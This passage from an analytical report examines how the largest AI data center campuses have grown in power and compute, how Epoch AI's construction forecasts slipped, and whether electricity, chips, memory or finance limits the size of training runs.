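| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| November 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the first six of these records. Power grew 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling about every ten months. To test the effect of measurement errors, Epoch AI randomly altered the dates and power figures 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. Most results fell between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

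Computing capacity grew faster than power. Epoch AI fitted a curve to ten observations from August 2024 to May 2026 and found that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Similar simulations gave a range of 2.3- to 5.1-fold. Dividing 3.3 by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives 1.43, so the largest campuses got about 43% more computing from each watt every year. This is close to the 40% annual improvement in chips that EPRI's white paper cites.

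Epoch AI has since lowered two of the ten observations. In June 2026 it credited Meta's Prometheus campus with setting the computing record in February and again in May, but its later data put the campus at 419,000 H100-equivalents throughout that period, fewer than New Carlisle had. The correction barely changes the trend because Colossus 2 passed a million in June. Extending the two curves to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,400 MW, so Colossus 2 was on trend in computing and about a tenth below trend in power.

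### The pause projected for 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents and no other campus to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected the computing capacity of the largest campus to return to trend around the end of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million.

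By December, both parts of this projection had changed. Colossus 2 had kept growing, and Epoch AI's August projection has it reaching 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, so the pause should begin later than expected. But the recovery looks weaker. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* now puts that campus at 2.25 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, about half of what the trend would require, and Hyperion has moved to the end of 2028.

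The power record may go unbroken for longer. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, and without Hyperion no known campus would exceed that until New Carlisle reaches 1,925 MW in March 2028. Even before Hyperion's date changed, Epoch AI found that the records it projected for 2028 were about half what the trend implied. In a fitted curve that allowed the growth rate to change, the doubling time after mid-2026 was 20 months, twice as long as before.

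Epoch AI calls this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on five projected campuses. Its researchers think they have found most of the sites that could set a record by 2028. But a fast builder can go from bare ground to 1 GW in about a year, so a campus started in early 2027 could still set a record in 2028.

### The forecasts of November 2025

When the database opened, Epoch AI predicted when each of the largest campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power or finish a phase of construction. Its later pages mostly give IT power, which the table converts to facility power by multiplying by Epoch AI's usual factors, 1.2 for the large cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners. The table gives a range where it is unclear which factor applies.

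| Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Later data | Slip | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | Backup generators unfinished |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | Cooling unfinished |
| Fairwater Atlanta, about 1 GW | March 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in June 2026 | Not reached | Last buildings late |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month | Unknown |
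| Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months | Gas plants and construction |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months | Buildings unfinished |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | September 2027 | May 2028 | 8 months | Redesign |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | December 2028 | 11 months | Gas plants |

Epoch AI had expected four or five campuses to pass 1 GW by July 2026. Two did, and Abilene probably followed in November. Misses of one to four months are smaller than the usual error in the dates, so they are weak evidence about any single campus. But all of the misses were delays, which suggests the forecasts were somewhat optimistic.

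Building most of these sites seems to have taken longer than supplying them with power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that five buildings still had unfinished backup generators in February 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that a 1 GW substation was nearly complete in January, when four of the eight buildings had few or no chillers. In July, the substation looked complete, but workers were still fitting out those buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that equipment was still lying around the fourth building in May.

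Microsoft's Wisconsin campus fell behind schedule because the company changed the plan. By May 2026 Microsoft had begun preparing the ground for nine new buildings in place of the original design, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that a month later Microsoft announced the site was "fully operational ahead of schedule". The announcement probably covers only the first phase, since Epoch AI counted one running building and expects the second in February 2027.

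Epoch AI's forecasts were more accurate on size than on dates. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the campus slightly exceeded that. It expected Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion each to reach about 5 million when complete, and now projects 4.5 million for Fairwater Wisconsin and 5.2 million for Hyperion. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) predicted 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin campus by late 2027. The new design has 2.263 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 to 3.2 GW with cooling and losses.

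### Finished buildings without power

Meta built much of Prometheus, its campus in New Albany, Ohio, out of weatherproof tents because they go up faster than ordinary buildings. The local utility, AEP Ohio, had stopped connecting new data centers. Meta responded by planning its own gas plants, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The first two, Socrates South and Socrates North, each have a capacity of 200 MW and supply only the data center (Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*).

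Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 to identify which of Meta's data center tents were running. At the Socrates South power plant, about 139 MW of the 200 MW of turbines were operating. Hot air was rising from four of the six tents beside the plant, and the other two were cold. Twelve more tents farther north looked complete, but their power plants were not ready yet.

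Each tent holds about 26 MW of computers, so the 14 idle tents could have added roughly 360 MW to the 471 MW then running. Epoch AI estimates that eight of them started by the end of November, when both plants were due to be fully operational. The other six depend on a third plant due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the tents were finished.

Power explains only part of the delay at Prometheus. Even with every tent running, the campus would have had about 830 MW of IT power in August, or 1 to 1.2 GW with overhead, and would have reached 1 GW about three months late instead of eight to fourteen. Three more buildings are still under construction and should open one by one between January and July 2027.

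At Hyperion the gap could be even longer. The campus had no running computers in September 2026, although satellite images from that month showed three complete buildings and several more at an advanced stage, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be operating by the end of 2028, when the first two of Entergy's three gas plants are due. Some buildings may open earlier if Entergy can supply them from the existing grid.

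Hyperion's new date is mostly a correction by Epoch AI, since Entergy's schedule for those plants had not changed. In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment in the site from $10 billion to $50 billion and described a 5 GW campus, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). Epoch AI's projections go only to the end of 2029, when they reach 2,064 MW of IT power.

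An idle building may not contain any chips yet. Computing hardware makes up about $30 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates each gigawatt of servers costs, and a tent costs less than an ordinary building. Meta can therefore finish a tent early at little cost and install the chips when power is available. Satellite images cannot show whether it has done this or already has unused chips inside.

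### Stargate

OpenAI's Stargate program had seven American sites under development in April 2026. Only the Abilene site was running, at 0.3 GW, about 3% of the more than 9 GW planned for 2029.

| Site | Planned facility power | Power supply | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | End of 2028 |
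| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Grid | Unknown |

Abilene grew quickly after April. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started in November. The full campus has 824 MW of IT power and took about two and a half years to complete from the first land clearing.

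OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site from which OpenAI had withdrawn. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site also faces local opposition.

The other sites must add about 8 GW in little more than two years. Epoch AI considers this possible because construction had begun at every site, although work at Lordstown had not gone beyond clearing land. It lists finance, equipment and politics as the main risks. It thinks on-site gas will probably save time and raise costs. But on-site gas can be delayed too, as it was in New Mexico, where the site's pipeline missed its August 2026 start date.

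### The largest campus and the largest run

A campus can have much more capacity than any training run on it uses. The two largest runs in *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data as of mid-2026, are xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 4 × 10²⁶. Both models date from 2025, and developers rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

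The formula at the start of the report gives a rough estimate of the power needed to train Grok 4. A 100-day run at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers would have needed about 145,000 H100s, or about 220 MW at the 1,500 watts per chip that xAI's first Memphis site used. A 200-day run would have needed 110 MW, and a 100-day run at 30% utilization would have needed 290 MW. The first Memphis site, which had 200,000 chips and about 300 MW in March 2025, could have supplied any of these.

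By November 2026, Colossus 2's chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 10²⁸ with 8-bit numbers, in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is 10 to 20 times the compute of Grok 4. These figures are an upper limit for one run, because xAI shares the campus with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and part of any large campus serves users or runs experiments.

Training runs have not always grown with the power available. According to the same data, GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than a sixth as much as the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI had access to more computing by then, so a lack of electricity is unlikely to explain the smaller run.

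The gap in computing capacity between the largest campuses and the largest training runs may close by the end of 2027. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if training compute kept growing at its usual rate. That is slightly more than the 2.25 million it now projects for Cedar Rapids, the largest campus expected by then. A developer on that trend would have to use the whole of the world's largest campus for a single run, or link several campuses.

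### The case that power is the limit

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the most direct evidence. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power, and that the supply of chips was no longer his problem. A binding limit on power would leave chips idle in this way, and Nadella had no obvious reason to exaggerate his company's difficulty.

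However, he was talking about Microsoft's whole cloud business, and a shortage of powered buildings can come from slow construction as well as from a slow utility. The shortage also eased. Between his remark and June 2026, Microsoft opened 369 MW of IT power in Wisconsin and another 315 MW near Atlanta, so the problem counts as a delay under this report's definitions.

Goldman Sachs' count of 86 canceled or delayed projects is broader, but local opposition accounts for 76 of them. All other causes, including slow grid connections, account for at most ten. The count is good evidence that developers have trouble getting permission to build, as the November ballot measures also suggest. It does little to show a shortage of electricity, although many opponents worry about their power bills. It also counts a small data center the same as a gigawatt campus.

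SemiAnalysis estimates that the American grid will run short of firm capacity by 2027, which would be a shortage of electricity itself. If that is right, developers that depend on the grid will soon have to wait for new power plants, whatever they offer to pay. The two largest campuses show that the shortage was not yet general. Amazon's New Carlisle campus takes all its power from the local utility, and it came closer to its forecast date than Colossus 2, which has its own gas turbines.

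Epoch AI's database probably understates how much a lack of power limited construction. It includes a planned campus only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed, so a developer that never found a site with enough power would not appear in it. A list of record holders has a similar bias, because it consists of the companies that were best at solving their power problem.

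### The case against

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because developers can afford more expensive sources. A month earlier, Epoch AI had called power "a key constraint for AI data centers". Both statements can be true if the constraint makes developers spend more without stopping them.

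The costs support the argument. SemiAnalysis puts the price of an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion, which adds 11% to the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of servers and their buildings.

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis also rejected headlines about widespread delays, although its own forecast for the grid is among the most pessimistic. It expects on-site generation to make up for the grid's shortfall, so that data centers keep growing.

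The weak point in this argument is the time it takes to get power. Meta can afford almost any price for electricity and is paying for its own gas plants, yet six finished tents at Prometheus may not have power until 2028. Money helps most when the equipment already exists, as it did when xAI rented turbines, and less when many developers want the same equipment at once. Waiting lists for turbines have grown since xAI placed its orders.

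The growth of the largest campus does not show whether power was the limit either. A campus that doubles its power every ten months might have doubled it every eight with unlimited electricity. Power was the limit if a developer had the money, chips and buildings for a larger run and lacked only the electricity. At Prometheus, Meta had the money and the buildings, and it may have had the chips. But the campus was already running 471 MW in August 2026, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, so Meta could have trained a model larger than any known one without the missing tents.

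On the evidence so far, difficulty getting power has delayed parts of several campuses and added roughly a tenth to the cost of some, but no developer is known to have given up a larger training run because of it. This could change in 2027, when the largest run may need a whole campus and any building still waiting for power would reduce the computing capacity available to it.

### Chips, memory and money

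Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest campuses. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with 3.3-fold for the largest campus and about 4.2-fold for the largest training runs. If these rates continue, the largest campus's share of new chips will have to rise by about a third each year, leaving a smaller share for other buyers. Otherwise, the campus will have to grow more slowly.

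The supply of chips is currently large enough to fill any one campus. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more than the capacity of Colossus 2. With chips as efficient as those at Microsoft's Atlanta campus, 2 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.7 GW of IT power, enough to fill a campus larger than any yet built.

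These sales are also indirect evidence that customers could power their chips, since they would eventually stop buying chips they could not plug in. Broadcom's shipments of computing capacity doubled in a single quarter. The evidence is limited because companies order chips long before delivery and may misjudge when their buildings will be ready, as Microsoft apparently did in 2025.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit training by reducing the number of finished chips. Memory is already the tightest limit for Huawei. For companies that buy from Nvidia or Broadcom, chip sales have kept growing, which suggests that memory has not yet stopped expansion, though it may have kept sales from growing faster.

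Money could become a limit before either. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. After that, as a group, they would have to borrow, raise new capital or spend their savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

Developers without a large existing business depend even more on outside money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In an August 2026 case study, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier computing. But Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would exceed $150 billion a year by late 2027.

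Cost as well as power supply may be keeping the campuses planned for 2028 small. To stay on the power trend, the largest campus would need about 4.6 GW of IT power in May 2028. At the roughly $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's current estimates, it would cost about $175 billion, twice as much as the planned Fairwater Wisconsin. If power is the limit, more finished buildings should sit idle for lack of electricity, as at Prometheus, whereas if money is the limit, developers should have power available but leave the buildings unbuilt.
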